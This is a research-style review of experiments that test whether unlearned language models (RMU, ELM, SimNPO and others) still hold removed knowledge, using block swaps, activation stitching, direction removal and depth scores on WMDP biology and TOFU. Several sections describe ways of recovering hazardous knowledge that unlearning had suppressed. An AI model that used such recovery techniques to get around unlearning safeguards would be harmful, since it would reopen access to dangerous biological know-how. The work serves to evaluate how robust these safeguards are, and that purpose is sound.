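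A layer that halves the answer signal violates the condition, and half the signal still gets through. A layer that subtracts 3 for every question about capitals satisfies the condition, and yet the hybrid's answer signal stays below zero. Both cases follow from an identity that is true of any matrix:

$$W_uh_o = W_uh_u + W_u(h_o-h_u)$$

The hybrid's output is the unlearned model's output plus the unlearned layer's response to the difference in features. The answer comes back only if that response contains it strongly enough to outweigh any suppression the unlearned layer adds.

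### When recovery is likely

In real models, a hybrid will probably recover removed knowledge if the later unlearned layers still respond to the direction in which the two models' features differ, meaning that a change along it alters each layer's output roughly as it would have in the original model. This prediction is an inference from the algebra and from experiments on other kinds of networks. Zhou and colleagues did not study unlearning, and the example leaves out nearly everything that makes a transformer complicated.

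The design of transformers makes recovery more likely. Because blocks only add to the residual stream, an answer signal that enters a block also leaves it unless the block writes something that cancels it. In the example, the first matrix is the identity plus a small correction that depends on the topic. The matrix that blocks the answer is the identity plus a correction equal to minus the answer signal, which a block would have to learn specifically. Later blocks have little chance to learn this during unlearning, because they rarely receive the signal once earlier blocks have removed it, and training cannot teach a block to cancel a signal that is absent. The signal is still present at the beginning of unlearning, however, so methods that update all blocks at once may teach some cancellation then.

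Laubrock's experiments offer some indirect support, although they concern fine-tuning and judgments about authorship. He trained linear probes on one checkpoint (base or fine-tuned) and applied them to the other, which approximately tests whether a later layer would still read the same direction. At the text positions, the probes transferred almost without loss. At the final prompt position, their $d'$ fell by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Some of what the base model represents near its output therefore lies along different directions in the fine-tuned model.

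He also exchanged activations at only some positions of the prompt, at layer 16 of Apertus. Inserting the base model's activations for the text into the fine-tuned model only changed the score from −0.04 to −0.11. Inserting those for the question after the text raised it to 0.41, nearly the base model's own 0.43. In this case the exchange affected the score at the positions where the two checkpoints differed, and the fine-tuned layers above processed the difference much as the base layers would have.

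In this exchange, as in the example with two numbers, the donor supplies the signal that restores the old behavior. A layer can read the answer "Canberra" from original features without having stored anything about Australia.

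## What happens when original blocks are put back into an unlearned model

If the later layers of an unlearned model still respond to the output of original layers, a hybrid of the two models should recover the removed knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi tested this most directly. They swapped blocks in both directions between the original Zephyr-7B and its RMU, ELM and SimNPO versions, then scored the hybrids on all 1,273 WMDP biology questions. Original blocks restored most of the lost accuracy for all three methods. One original block was enough for RMU and two for ELM, while SimNPO required somewhere between four and eight.

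### Block swaps in both directions

| Unlearned model | Blocks taken from the original | Accuracy | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | none | 30.3% | 0% |
| RMU | 6 | 63% | 94% |
| RMU | 7 | 62% | 91% |
| RMU | 8 | 47% | 48% |
| RMU | any two of 6–8 | 64–66% | 97–103% |
| ELM | none | 24.2% | 0% |
| ELM | 5 | 24% | about 0% |
| ELM | 6 and 7 | 60% | 88% |
| ELM | 7 and 8 | 64% | 98% |
| ELM | any three of 5–8 | 62–65% | 93–100% |
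| SimNPO | none | 46.0% | 0% |
| SimNPO | best single block | 55% | 47% |
| SimNPO | best four neighboring blocks | 62% | 84% |
| SimNPO | eight neighboring blocks, starting at any of 6–11 | 62–64% | 84–95% |

With 1,273 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The hybrids that score 62% to 66% are therefore hard to tell apart from one another or from the original model, which scores 65.0%. The score for block 8, 47%, is clearly lower.

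Some of these rows come from the reverse swap, which puts an unlearned block into the original model. RMU changed only three blocks, so the table covers all eight ways of combining it with the original. An RMU model with two original blocks is the same as an original model with one RMU block, so the "any two" row also shows that one RMU block does no measurable harm to the original. A single ELM block does almost as little harm, leaving accuracy at 62% to 65%. Accuracy falls to 30% only with all three RMU blocks.

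Sharma and Trivedi put ELM's blocks 6 to 8 into the original model and got 24% accuracy. This hybrid is the same as an ELM model with only block 5 restored, so restoring block 5 alone recovers none of the hazardous knowledge. They write that restoring one edited block undoes both RMU and ELM, but the figures they give don't support this for ELM. They report no accuracy for restoring block 6, 7 or 8 alone.

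SimNPO changed every block, and its effect is harder to trace to particular blocks. Restoring the best single original block recovers about half of the points lost to unlearning. Choosing the best of 32 blocks slightly inflates this figure, but a nine-point gain is too large to be luck. When SimNPO blocks are put into the original model instead, the most damaging run of eight lowers its score only to 57%, producing 42% of the full drop.

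The edited blocks do not each remove a separate share of the accuracy. If they did, the gains from the three single-block swaps in RMU would add up to the 35 points that unlearning removed, but they add up to 81. Putting RMU's block 6 into the original model would also lower accuracy by 33 points, the same amount that returning the original block 6 adds to the RMU model, but it barely lowers accuracy at all.

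Other kinds of fine-tuning can be much harder to undo this way. Sharma and Trivedi also put base-model blocks into Llama-2-7B-chat and counted how often it refused harmful requests. With one, two or four neighboring base blocks, it still refused 94% to 99% of them. Eight blocks lowered refusals to 33% at one position in the network but had almost no effect at others. In two other safety-trained models, using up to eight base blocks never lowered refusals below 88% (Qwen2.5-7B) or 72% (Tülu-3-8B-SFT). RMU and ELM are easier to reverse at least partly because they changed so few blocks that restoring one or two removes a large share of the change.

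### Restoring blocks from the bottom up

Stitching the original model into an unlearned model at layer $l$ restores blocks 1 to $l$, so increasing $l$ shows how accuracy changes as more original blocks are restored. Sharma and Trivedi ran this test on the three unlearned models with 100 biology questions. The original model scored 70% on these questions, while RMU scored 26%, ELM 24% and SimNPO 53%.

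RMU jumped to the original's level at layer 6, with its edited blocks 7 and 8 still running. ELM rose only part of the way at layer 6, and almost all of its edited blocks had to go before the score recovered. SimNPO climbed gradually and reached the original's level between layers 11 and 13, although the 19 to 21 blocks above the stitch all came from the unlearned model. With only 100 questions, each point has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but the full set of 1,273 gives similar results at the layers where Sharma and Trivedi used it:

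| Unlearned model | Stitch at layer | Accuracy on 1,273 questions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 6 | 63.2% |
| RMU | 7 | 65.8% |
| ELM | 7 | 62.5% |
| SimNPO | 14 | 65.4% |

They also tested the hybrid at each layer on MMLU, to see whether stitching affects the unlearned topic in particular. MMLU accuracy stayed flat for RMU, rose slightly for ELM and hardly moved for SimNPO. This is evidence that a general improvement did not cause the higher WMDP scores, and it means the hybrids did not break. But the check is coarse because it used only 60 MMLU questions. The margin of error is about 13 points, so a hybrid could lose a tenth of its general knowledge undetected.

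Sharma and Trivedi's block swaps suggest that the changes that matter in SimNPO extend beyond blocks 5 to 10, the range they infer from the sweep. Restoring blocks 11 to 18 brought accuracy to at least 62% even though blocks 5 to 10 still had their unlearned weights, so the changes in those early blocks are evidently not enough to keep the score down alone. When they ran the sweep in reverse, with SimNPO blocks at the bottom and original blocks on top, they had to include SimNPO's blocks up to 16 before the unlearning took effect.

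A sweep in one direction generally can't locate a change precisely. If accuracy returns at layer 12, the unlearning may have been confined to blocks 1 to 12, or it may also have changed later blocks too weakly to overcome the original signal. Only the reverse sweep can distinguish these, and for RMU and ELM both directions point to roughly the same blocks.

The three methods can't be ranked fairly by how many blocks each needed, because they differ in their loss, in the blocks they updated and in how much accuracy they removed. The way the weights were updated may also explain part of the difference in block counts. Sharma and Trivedi taught Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests and varied only the training recipe. With low-rank adapters, which ELM also uses, stitching in the base model's activations halved the trained effect at layers 12 to 20. With full fine-tuning on the same data, the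 effect was not halved until layer 30 or 31, or not at all. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, and the experiment tested refusals rather than removed facts, but the recipe is a plausible reason why SimNPO needed more original blocks than ELM.

### A threshold that fits the RMU results

A simple calculation reproduces most of the RMU pattern. Suppose the original model represents the answer to a question as a signal of strength 1, each RMU block subtracts 0.3 from it, and the model answers correctly if more than 0.25 remains.

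| RMU blocks in the model | Signal left | Correct answer? | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | yes | 65.0% |
| 1 | 0.7 | yes | 64–66% |
| 2 | 0.4 | yes | 63%, 62% or 47% |
| 3 | 0.1 | no | 30.3% |

Putting one original block back into the RMU model restores the hazardous knowledge because the signal had fallen only just below the cutoff. The original model's signal is far enough above the cutoff that swapping in one RMU block has no effect. Any cutoff between 0.1 and 0.4 gives the same results.

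Assuming that the three blocks have equal effects doesn't explain the 47% for block 8. Suppose blocks 6 and 7 each subtract 0.35 from the signal and block 8 subtracts 0.2, and that half of the questions need a signal of 0.2 and the other half need 0.4. Restoring block 6 or 7 then leaves a signal of 0.45, which is enough for all the questions. Restoring block 8 leaves 0.3, which is enough for half of them, close to the measured recovery fraction of 48%. But this version has so many adjustable numbers that it could fit almost any result.

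The calculation illustrates one possible mechanism but does not establish it, and others fit equally well. Each RMU block might halve the signal instead of subtracting from it, in which case restoring one block would lift the signal from 0.125 to 0.25, above a cutoff of 0.2. Or the signal might stay at full strength while each RMU block adds one unit of noise, and the later blocks might tolerate two units but not three. The answer would then never have been removed, whereas subtraction would have taken at least part of it out of the residual stream.

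RMU's loss suggests that noise explains much of the effect. The loss pushes the residual stream toward a random vector, and all three edited blocks write to that stream, so training tends to change all three and they produce the effect jointly. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, reports that removing the noise from the stream made the model mostly coherent again on hazardous topics and recovered a significant part of the knowledge, but not all of it. The note therefore proposes a second, deeper mechanism that keeps some knowledge inaccessible even without the noise. One test of the noise explanation would be to measure the size of the random vector in each of the eight hybrids and see whether accuracy falls once that size passes some level.

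### Restoring parts of a block

A block swap replaces attention and MLP together. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, had earlier taken the block apart to find which piece carries the effect of unlearning. They rely on a common description of the MLP as a memory with two sets of weights:

$$M^\ell = f(W_K^\ell x^\ell)\,W_V^\ell = m^\ell W_V^\ell$$

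Here $x^\ell$ is the vector that enters the MLP of layer $\ell$, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. The key weights $W_K^\ell$ detect patterns in the input, such as text about Australia's capital, and the coefficients $m^\ell$ measure how strongly each pattern is present. Each row of the value weights $W_V^\ell$ is a vector that makes certain words, such as "Canberra", more likely. The MLP adds these vectors, weighted by the coefficients, to the residual stream. Unlearning could damage the value vectors, or it could leave them intact and reduce the coefficients. It could also change the information that attention passes along.

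Hong and colleagues unlearned ten well-known concepts from each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. The concepts included Harry Potter, Star Wars and the Olympic Games. For each one they collected 6,000 passages from the model's pretraining data or, for Llama, from a public replica of it. They used two methods, gradient difference and direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training. Then they restored one ingredient at a time, in windows of five neighboring layers, and measured the result with a Knowledge Recovery Score:

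$$\text{KRS} = 1-\frac{\text{mean squared error between } L^{*o} \text{ and } L}{\text{mean squared error between } L^{*} \text{ and } L}$$

$L$ stands for the original model's logits, the scores it gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. $L^{*}$ stands for the unlearned model's logits, and $L^{*o}$ for its logits after restoration. Both errors are averages over the next 30 tokens and ten questions per concept. A score of 1 means the restored logits match the original's, and 0 means they are as far from the original's as they were before restoration.

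| What they restored | KRS |
|---|---|
| Value weights, in any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, from layer 15 on | above 0.3 |
| Attention outputs, from layer 27 on | above 0.4 |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at the peak |

Restoring attention in one layer also changes the coefficients in later layers, so Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment while holding everything else at its unlearned values. Attention then contributed little, about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo, but the coefficients of the last three layers still reached 0.8 or more. Hong and colleagues conclude that these unlearning methods leave the stored knowledge in place and change how the model retrieves it.

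The KRS resembles a recovery fraction but is on a different scale because it squares the errors. At a score of 0.8, the restored model's logits are still 45% as far from the original's as the unlearned model's were, and at 0.9 they are 32% as far. The KRS can also miss a complete recovery. Suppose the original gives "Canberra" a logit of 6 and "Sydney" 2, while the unlearned model gives them 2 and 6. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a restored model with logits of 10 and 6 gives the two cities the same probabilities as the original, but its KRS is 0. Scores from these experiments therefore can't be plotted on one chart with WMDP accuracies.

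### What the value weights can and cannot tell

The near-zero score for the value weights leaves open whether unlearning changed them, because the MLP multiplies each value vector by its coefficient. Suppose the vector for Canberra had strength 1 and a coefficient of 2 before unlearning, so that it contributed 2 to the answer. If unlearning reduces the strength to 0.9 and the coefficient to 0.05, the contribution falls to 0.045. Restoring the value vector alone raises it only to 0.05. While the coefficient stays near zero, restoring the vector would recover little more even if unlearning had damaged it badly, so the test can't detect the damage.

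The coefficient experiment is better evidence. In the example, restoring the coefficient raises the contribution to 1.8 because the slightly damaged vector still works. When Hong and colleagues restored the original coefficients in the last layers but kept the unlearned value weights, most of the original output came back, so those value vectors must still have been usable.

However, the comparison between value weights and coefficients is uneven. The value weights are the same for every question, while the coefficients are activations that the original model computed from the question being asked, with all of its earlier layers intact. Inserting these coefficients near the output therefore carries over much of the original model's computation of the answer. A comparable test of weights would restore the key weights $W_K$ and let the unlearned model compute its own coefficients, but Hong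 and colleagues did not try this.

A block swap restores the key and attention weights as well as the value weights, and every coefficient in the hybrid comes from the hybrid's own residual stream. That alone would let block swaps succeed where restoring value weights failed. The contrast is sharper for RMU, because the only matrices its released code changes are value weights. If the public RMU model came from that code, as seems likely, swapping in the original block 6 restores only value weights, yet it regains 94% of the lost accuracy.

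The two results don't conflict, because the unlearning methods differ. RMU changes only the value weights of three early blocks, so restoring some of them helps recover the removed knowledge. Gradient difference and DPO are trained on the model's output and can update every weight, and their effect ended up mostly in the last layers' coefficients. The results show that unlearning spares the value weights under some training methods but not all.

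Other work supports the view that methods of the second kind take effect in the late layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after unlearning in five languages. The two sets of activations pointed in almost the same direction over the first two-thirds of the layers, with a somewhat larger difference for Chinese, and diverged sharply after that. The paper takes this as evidence that the knowledge stays encoded in the earlier layers. The similarity makes that plausible but doesn't prove it, because a small difference in direction can have a large effect.

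A late effect also doesn't mean the last layers are the best place to unlearn. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), which reinserts blocks into the original model as part of training, found that updating only the last two layers gave poor unlearning, even though the forget set produced large gradients there. Its method leaves those layers out.

### Moving weights into a model that never had the knowledge

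Swapping weights can also transfer knowledge. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, on facts about a set of people. They then copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the model as it was before fine-tuning, which had never learned those facts, and measured how much more probable the right answers became. Copying only the MLP weights gave 79% of the gain from copying MLP and attention weights together, and copying only the attention weights gave 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so the two gains must overlap. Most of the gain came from layers 8 to 15.

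The receiving model in this experiment had not yet learned the knowledge, so everything it gained came from the donor's weights and none of it could have resurfaced from its own. An original block put back into an unlearned model could also restore knowledge at least partly by supplying it directly. The experiment moved whole MLPs, including the key weights, so it doesn't contradict the near-zero score for value weights alone.

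Ko and colleagues borrowed the idea from weight grafting. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) refines grafting by letting the choice of weights change from token to token. For example, a person's name might pass through the fine-tuned weights while the rest of the sentence passes through the pretrained ones. The method would suit unlearned models well, but the paper applies it to facts learned in fine-tuning.

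### Unlearned activations in the original model

The reverse sweep measures how much unlearned layers damage the original model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned a similar experiment into a score and applied it to eight unlearning methods. They used a small Llama model and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Because these authors don't exist, researchers can train a second model and be certain it has never seen the forget set.

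They first take the residual stream at one layer of this second model, which never learned the answer, and put it into the original model at the positions where the answer should appear. This makes the right answer less probable, and the size of the drop indicates how much information about the answer the original held at that layer. They then do the same with the unlearned model's residual stream. The score is 0 if there is no drop and 1 if the drop is equally large, which means the unlearned model's activations contain no more of the answer than the second model's.

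| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| IdkNLL (trains the model to answer "I don't know") | 0.251 |
| Gradient difference | 0.515 |
| NPO | 0.619 |
| RMU | 0.667 |
| IdkDPO (prefers "I don't know" to the right answer) | 0.686 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 |
| AltPO (prefers a plausible alternative answer) | 0.816 |
| UNDIAL (imitates the model's own adjusted predictions) | 0.871 |

SimNPO scores somewhat higher than RMU. This agrees with the Zephyr results, where undoing SimNPO took more original blocks than undoing RMU. The agreement is only loose because the models and facts differ and the scores depend on the training settings. For example, NPO's score rose by almost 0.2 with different settings.

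An average can also hide large differences between types of question. In one IdkNLL model, yes/no questions scored 0.624 and questions about people's names scored 0.025. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a kind of denial when the right answer is "yes" but is unrelated to a name, so the model stops giving the name but still stores it.

### When the receiver has forgotten, or never knew

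In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a successful restoration may reveal little about the unlearned model. They used 12 methods to make image classifiers forget one class, such as birds. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, to find the features typical of that class. Finally, they pushed those features toward their values in the original model and ran the remaining layers of the unlearned model.

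Accuracy on birds returned to 100% for several methods that had reduced it to 0%. It also rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer, in a model retrained without any bird pictures. Jang and colleagues conclude that this model inherited the bird features from the network it started from, which had been pretrained on a much larger collection of images. Their intervention was stronger than a plain stitch because it moved each feature ten times as far as the gap between the two models, so some of the recovery may come from exaggerated signals that neither model would produce.

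Only EU-K, which resets layers, stayed at 0% at every layer tested. This is expected, because fresh weights don't respond to the old signal unless training rebuilds that response.

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and another, the oracle, on everything except the forget set. The oracle predicted 61% of the answer tokens in the forget set, because many of them can be predicted from the wording or the preceding tokens. When they replaced a single vector, the oracle's residual stream at the last position, with the one from the fully trained copy, accuracy rose to 100%.

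Close to the output, the replacement works trivially, because the last layer's vector already determines the next token. But for many tokens it worked from an intermediate layer onward, at a depth that varied widely between tokens. The oracle had never seen these facts, so the vector must have contained the answer. Something similar happens in Zephyr. When Sharma and Trivedi shuffled the answer options in the donor's copy of a question, the hybrids mostly picked the letter that was correct in the donor's copy.

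## Whether recovered answers come from the unlearned model or from the original parts

A hybrid with one original block and 31 blocks from the RMU model answers about 63% of the WMDP biology questions. It is tempting to conclude that the unlearned model had kept the knowledge all along. The argument runs like this:

1. The hybrid answers the questions correctly.
2. Nearly all of its blocks come from the unlearned model.
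3. Therefore the unlearned model still held the knowledge.

The conclusion may well be true of RMU, but it doesn't follow, because accuracy is a property of the whole hybrid, and the number of blocks from each model doesn't show which blocks the answers depend on. Suppose the original model stored the capital of Australia only in block 6, and unlearning erased it. Restoring the original block 6 would make the hybrid output Canberra again, even though 31 of its 32 blocks come from a model that had lost the fact.

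If all 32 blocks are replaced with blocks from the original, the hybrid is the original model. It scores 65% regardless of what unlearning did, and would do so even if the receiver had started with random weights. Any series of swaps ends in full recovery if it goes on long enough, so recovery alone is not evidence about the receiver. Recovery after very few swaps might be, but only when compared with the number of original blocks that a model without the knowledge would need.

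The second premise is also ambiguous for RMU, because the 29 blocks that RMU did not change are identical in the original and unlearned models, so they could be said to come from either.

The knowledge may also be split between the unlearned model and the original blocks. Recalling a fact can take several steps. For example, an early block might add "country with a capital" to the representation of Australia, and a later block might turn that into Canberra. If unlearning destroyed only the early step, the original early block would supply the information that the unlearned model's later block needs to produce the answer.

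### Whose question the hybrid answers

Sharma and Trivedi acknowledge that the donor may supply the knowledge, and they ran two controls to test this. In the first, they gave the donor each question with its answer options reordered, so that the correct answer had a different letter, and gave the receiver the original order. They stitched the donor's activations into the receiver at every position and compared the hybrid's answers with both answer keys.

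| Unlearned model | Stitch at layer | Letter correct in the donor's copy | Letter correct in the receiver's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 6 | 60.6% | 12.6% |
| RMU | 7 | 63.8% | 11.8% |
| ELM | 7 | 62.5% | 12.0% |
| SimNPO | 14 | 64.0% | 11.0% |

The figures in the last column are about what chance would produce, so the receiver's copy of the question had no visible effect on the answers. For example, the RMU hybrid at layer 6 misses the donor's letter 39.4% of the time, and choosing evenly among the other three letters would give each one 13.1%.

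Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the donor's activations carry the answer into the hybrid. Their control confirms that the hybrid answers the donor's question, but it does not show which blocks find the answer. Because the stitch covers every position, the hybrid at layer 6 amounts to a single model that reads only the shuffled question, and any model able to answer that question would choose the letter that is correct in the shuffled copy. The table would look the same if the first six blocks passed on only a clean representation of the words and all the biology knowledge were in the RMU model's later blocks.

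In the second control, they stitched only the last position of the prompt, or only the last five, so the receiver processed the rest of the question. At layer 6, RMU scored 30.7% with one position and 29.9% with five, against 30.6% with no stitch. ELM stayed at 24% at layer 7. SimNPO rose slightly at layer 14, from 46.0% with no stitch to 47.5% with one position and 52.1% with five.

This is more informative, because the model gives its answer at the last position. If the original had computed the answer there by layer 6, the stitch would probably have carried it over. So the later blocks apparently still had to get information from the question and the options. The result also doesn't show that the RMU model lacks the knowledge, because with only the end of the prompt repaired, its later blocks still process the question through RMU's noise. SimNPO's gain of six points suggests that part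 of the answer has reached the end of the prompt by layer 14 in the original model.

### Recovery without the original's answers

Only experiments that don't use the original model's activations for the test question can show that the unlearned model kept some of the knowledge. Linear probes are one such method, and Sharma and Trivedi trained two kinds on each model's own residual stream. One kind predicts the letter of the right answer, and the other judges each answer choice separately as correct or incorrect.

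| Model | Probe for the letter | Probe for each option |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 63% |
| RMU | 33% | 48% |
| ELM | 32% | 51% |
| SimNPO | 53% | 59% |

Guessing gives 25%, and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored 23% to 28%. The letter probes' scores roughly match the weak probe results that Li and colleagues reported for RMU in 2024. The option probes scored much higher on the same models. The RMU and ELM models evidently still represent some difference between right and wrong options but don't convert it into an answer letter. However, a probe also learns from its training questions, so part of its score may reflect what right answers tend to look like rather than biology knowledge in the model.

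A more convincing experiment left the model to answer for itself. Sharma and Trivedi averaged the unlearned model's activations over WMDP biology questions, did the same for MMLU questions, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. If $d$ is that direction scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation $h$ means

$$h' = h - (h\cdot d)\,d$$

so that $h'$ no longer varies along $d$. In RMU, this direction probably contains much of the noise, since RMU pushes hazardous text toward one fixed vector and leaves other text alone. They also tried adding the average difference between the original's activations and the unlearned model's, which does require the original. The test used 891 held-out questions.

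| Model | Change at one layer | WMDP biology | MMLU | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | none | 31.0% | 55.5% | 0% |
| RMU | own direction removed | 48.9% | 56.4% | 53% |
| RMU | twice the average difference added | 55.2% | 56.2% | 71% |
| ELM | none | 24.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| ELM | own direction removed | 39.4% | 49.8% | 37% |
| SimNPO | none | 44.7% | 48.9% | 0% |
| SimNPO | average difference added | 59.8% | 54.9% | 74% |

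The recovery fractions are calculated by assuming that the original model scores 65.0% on these questions, as it does on the full set. Random vectors of the same length changed biology accuracy by less than two points in all three models.

These gains are hard to attribute to a donor, because the change is the same for every question. One fixed vector can remove a disturbance that affects all biology questions, but it cannot contain the answers to 891 different ones. The model's correct answers after the change therefore come from its own weights. The same reasoning applies to the average difference, even though the original model was used to help compute it.

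I therefore think the table is good evidence that all three models retained a substantial part of what they had seemed to lose, though the exact shares are less certain. SimNPO's MMLU score rose by six points along with its biology score, so some of its gain looks like general repair. A score above 25% also doesn't always require the hazardous facts, because a model with ordinary scientific knowledge can rule out implausible options. RMU may have suppressed that skill on biology questions too. If so, removing the direction would restore the skill and make the model seem to have retained more hazardous knowledge than it did.

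A uniform shift seems to explain much more of the unlearning in the Zephyr models than of the refusals that safety training produced in Llama-2. When Sharma and Trivedi added the average difference between the base and chat models to Llama-2-7B-chat at layer 10, the model still refused 94% of harmful requests, while a full stitch at that layer cut refusals to about 30%.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* applies the same idea with stricter precautions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on TOFU's invented authors and then trained the models to answer "I don't know" about 1% of them. To find the shift that unlearning causes, they went back to the fine-tuned model and unlearned a different group of authors. The average change in activations on English questions about this other group gave them a direction $g^{(l)}$ for each layer $l$. They then subtracted it from the model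 under test, which had unlearned the first group:

$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} - \alpha\,\lVert h^{(l)}\rVert_2\; g^{(l)}$$

Scaling by the length of $h^{(l)}$ keeps the change proportional to the activation, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The researchers applied the change at three neighboring layers. They computed $g^{(l)}$ without using any questions about the forgotten authors, yet the change recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. It also partly worked for questions in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Random directions produced small gains.

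The recovered facts must have been in the unlearned models, since a direction computed from other authors cannot contain them. The percentages are upper bounds, because the researchers chose $\alpha$ and the number of layers that gave the best result on the forget set. The models had learned these facts in a brief round of fine-tuning, and knowledge from pretraining, such as the biology in WMDP, may respond differently.

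### The Unlearning Depth Score

A successful direction shows that a model retained something, but a failed one is inconclusive because the researchers may have tried the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues' Unlearning Depth Score works in both cases. It puts the unlearned model's activations into the original model, which can certainly use the answer if the activations contain it.

Call the comparison model that never saw the forget set the retain model. For a question whose answer has $T$ tokens, $s_t$ is the log-probability that the original gives answer token $t$, and $s_t^{\text{ret}}$ is its value once the retain model's residual stream has replaced the original's at layer $l$ in the answer positions. The average drop is

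$$\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(s_t - s_t^{\text{ret}}\big)$$

Repeating this with the unlearned model as donor gives $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. The score for the question is a weighted average of the ratio between the two drops:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_{l\in K}\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l\cdot\operatorname{clip}\!\big(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l/\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l,\,0,\,1\big)}{\sum_{l\in K}\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l}$$

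Here $K$ is the set of layers where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$ exceeds 0.05, and "clip" sets negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. The model's score is the average over all questions.

Lee and colleagues include the retain model because the receiver contains the answer and may be able to rebuild it from positions that the experiment didn't change. If the retain model's activations hardly lower the answer's probability at some layer, the receiver is evidently rebuilding the answer, and the score excludes that layer. At the remaining layers, the retain model provides a measure of how much a donor without the knowledge lowers the answer's probability.

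In one example, a model trained to prefer "I don't know" was asked a question whose answer is "historical fiction". At one late layer, the retain model's activations lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.299 and the unlearned model's lowered it by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score across all layers was 0.209, which means most of the information remained. A common alternative, the logit lens, feeds a layer's activations directly into the output layer. Its score for the same example was 0.801, which would mean the information was mostly erased. Unlearning had changed the activations so that the output layer could no longer decode them directly, but the original model's remaining blocks still could.

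Lee and colleagues tested the score on 60 small Llama models, 30 trained on data that included the forget set and 30 on data without it. Given one random model from each group, the score ranked the two correctly 97.1% of the time, more often than any of the 19 other measures they tried. A threshold of 0.77 separated the groups best. Of the eight methods scored in the previous section, only AltPO and UNDIAL are above that threshold.

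They also tested 150 unlearned models to see whether the score stays stable when the weights are compressed to 4 bits or the model is trained on the forget set for one more epoch. On a scale where 1 means perfectly stable, stability was 0.968 for compression and 0.900 for retraining. This is useful because many measures of forgetting change sharply after a little retraining.

The score can still exaggerate how deeply RMU removes knowledge, because passing RMU's large random vector to the original model would disrupt its predictions whether or not the answer was also present. Lee and colleagues note that clipping the score hides this disruption, since a model that drifts far beyond the retain model gets the same score of 1 as a model that matches it.

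All of these tests used TOFU, where a retain model takes little compute to train. No retain model exists for Zephyr, whose knowledge of biology comes from pretraining. Averaging $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$ over layers and questions doesn't require a retain model, and it ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994), but a ranking doesn't measure how much knowledge any particular model kept.

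### Restoring a class the model never saw

In experiments on image classifiers, Jang and colleagues restore the features of a forgotten class to an unlearned model. They call the unlearning suppression if the model then recognizes the class again, and deletion if it does not. Their experiments show how much this interpretation depends on a baseline like the retain model.

To check that the features they had picked were specific to the class, they switched them off. Accuracy on the class fell by 83 to 99 percentage points, while accuracy on the other classes changed by less than one point. To restore feature $j$ in the unlearned model, they set it to

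$$\hat h[j] = h_{\text{unl}}[j] + \alpha\,\big(h_{\text{orig}}[j]-h_{\text{unl}}[j]\big)$$

with $\alpha=10$. The values $h_{\text{orig}}[j]$ come from the original model's response to the same picture, so a picture of a bird brings the original's "bird" signal with it.

Jang and colleagues conclude that most unlearning methods only suppress knowledge. But restoration also worked on retrained models, for both gas pumps and birds. At layer 8, it raised the accuracy of a model retrained without gas pumps from 0% to 43%, and only one of the 11 other methods gained more at that layer. At layer 10, the retrained model reached 99%.

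Against this baseline, high restoration is weak evidence that a method kept anything of the forget set. Inherited features plausibly explain the retrained models' results, because the pretraining images probably included birds and gas pumps. But the donor could also have produced these results, since such an amplified signal might push any compatible network toward the right class. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a receiver whose pretraining had also left out the class.

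### When a failed or successful splice misleads

Jang and colleagues take the lack of any restoration in EU-K, the method that resets layers, to mean that the knowledge was deleted. The original layers could also be incompatible with the new ones, which may represent information differently.

The same problem would affect a model retrained from scratch. Suppose someone trains a second Zephyr from new random weights on the same data, including the hazardous biology, and splices the original's lower blocks into it. The hybrid would almost certainly produce gibberish and score about 25% on WMDP, which is chance. A reader could wrongly conclude from that score that the second model knew no biology, when it knew as much as the original. Testing the hybrid on harmless questions too would help catch this error. If its MMLU score has also dropped to chance, the splice has failed and the WMDP score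 doesn't show whether the second model knew any biology.

Researchers who compare separately trained networks usually get around this with a trained connector, but several critiques since 2022 have shown that this method can be badly misleading. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small image networks at every possible pair of layers. Activations from late layers worked well in much earlier layers of the receiving network, although the researchers had expected good results only between layers at similar depths. They suspected that the connector was "hacking" the receiving network by producing artificial signals that led to the right class, but they could not confirm this with their measurements.

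Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for this. They compared a network's layers with one another as a sanity check, since each layer should be most similar to itself. Connectors trained on the classification task passed for only 64% of layers in one kind of network and 24% in another. Detectors trained to recognize a layer's normal activations could usually distinguish them from the connectors' output. The connectors were reaching high accuracy with signals that the receiver never gets in ordinary use.

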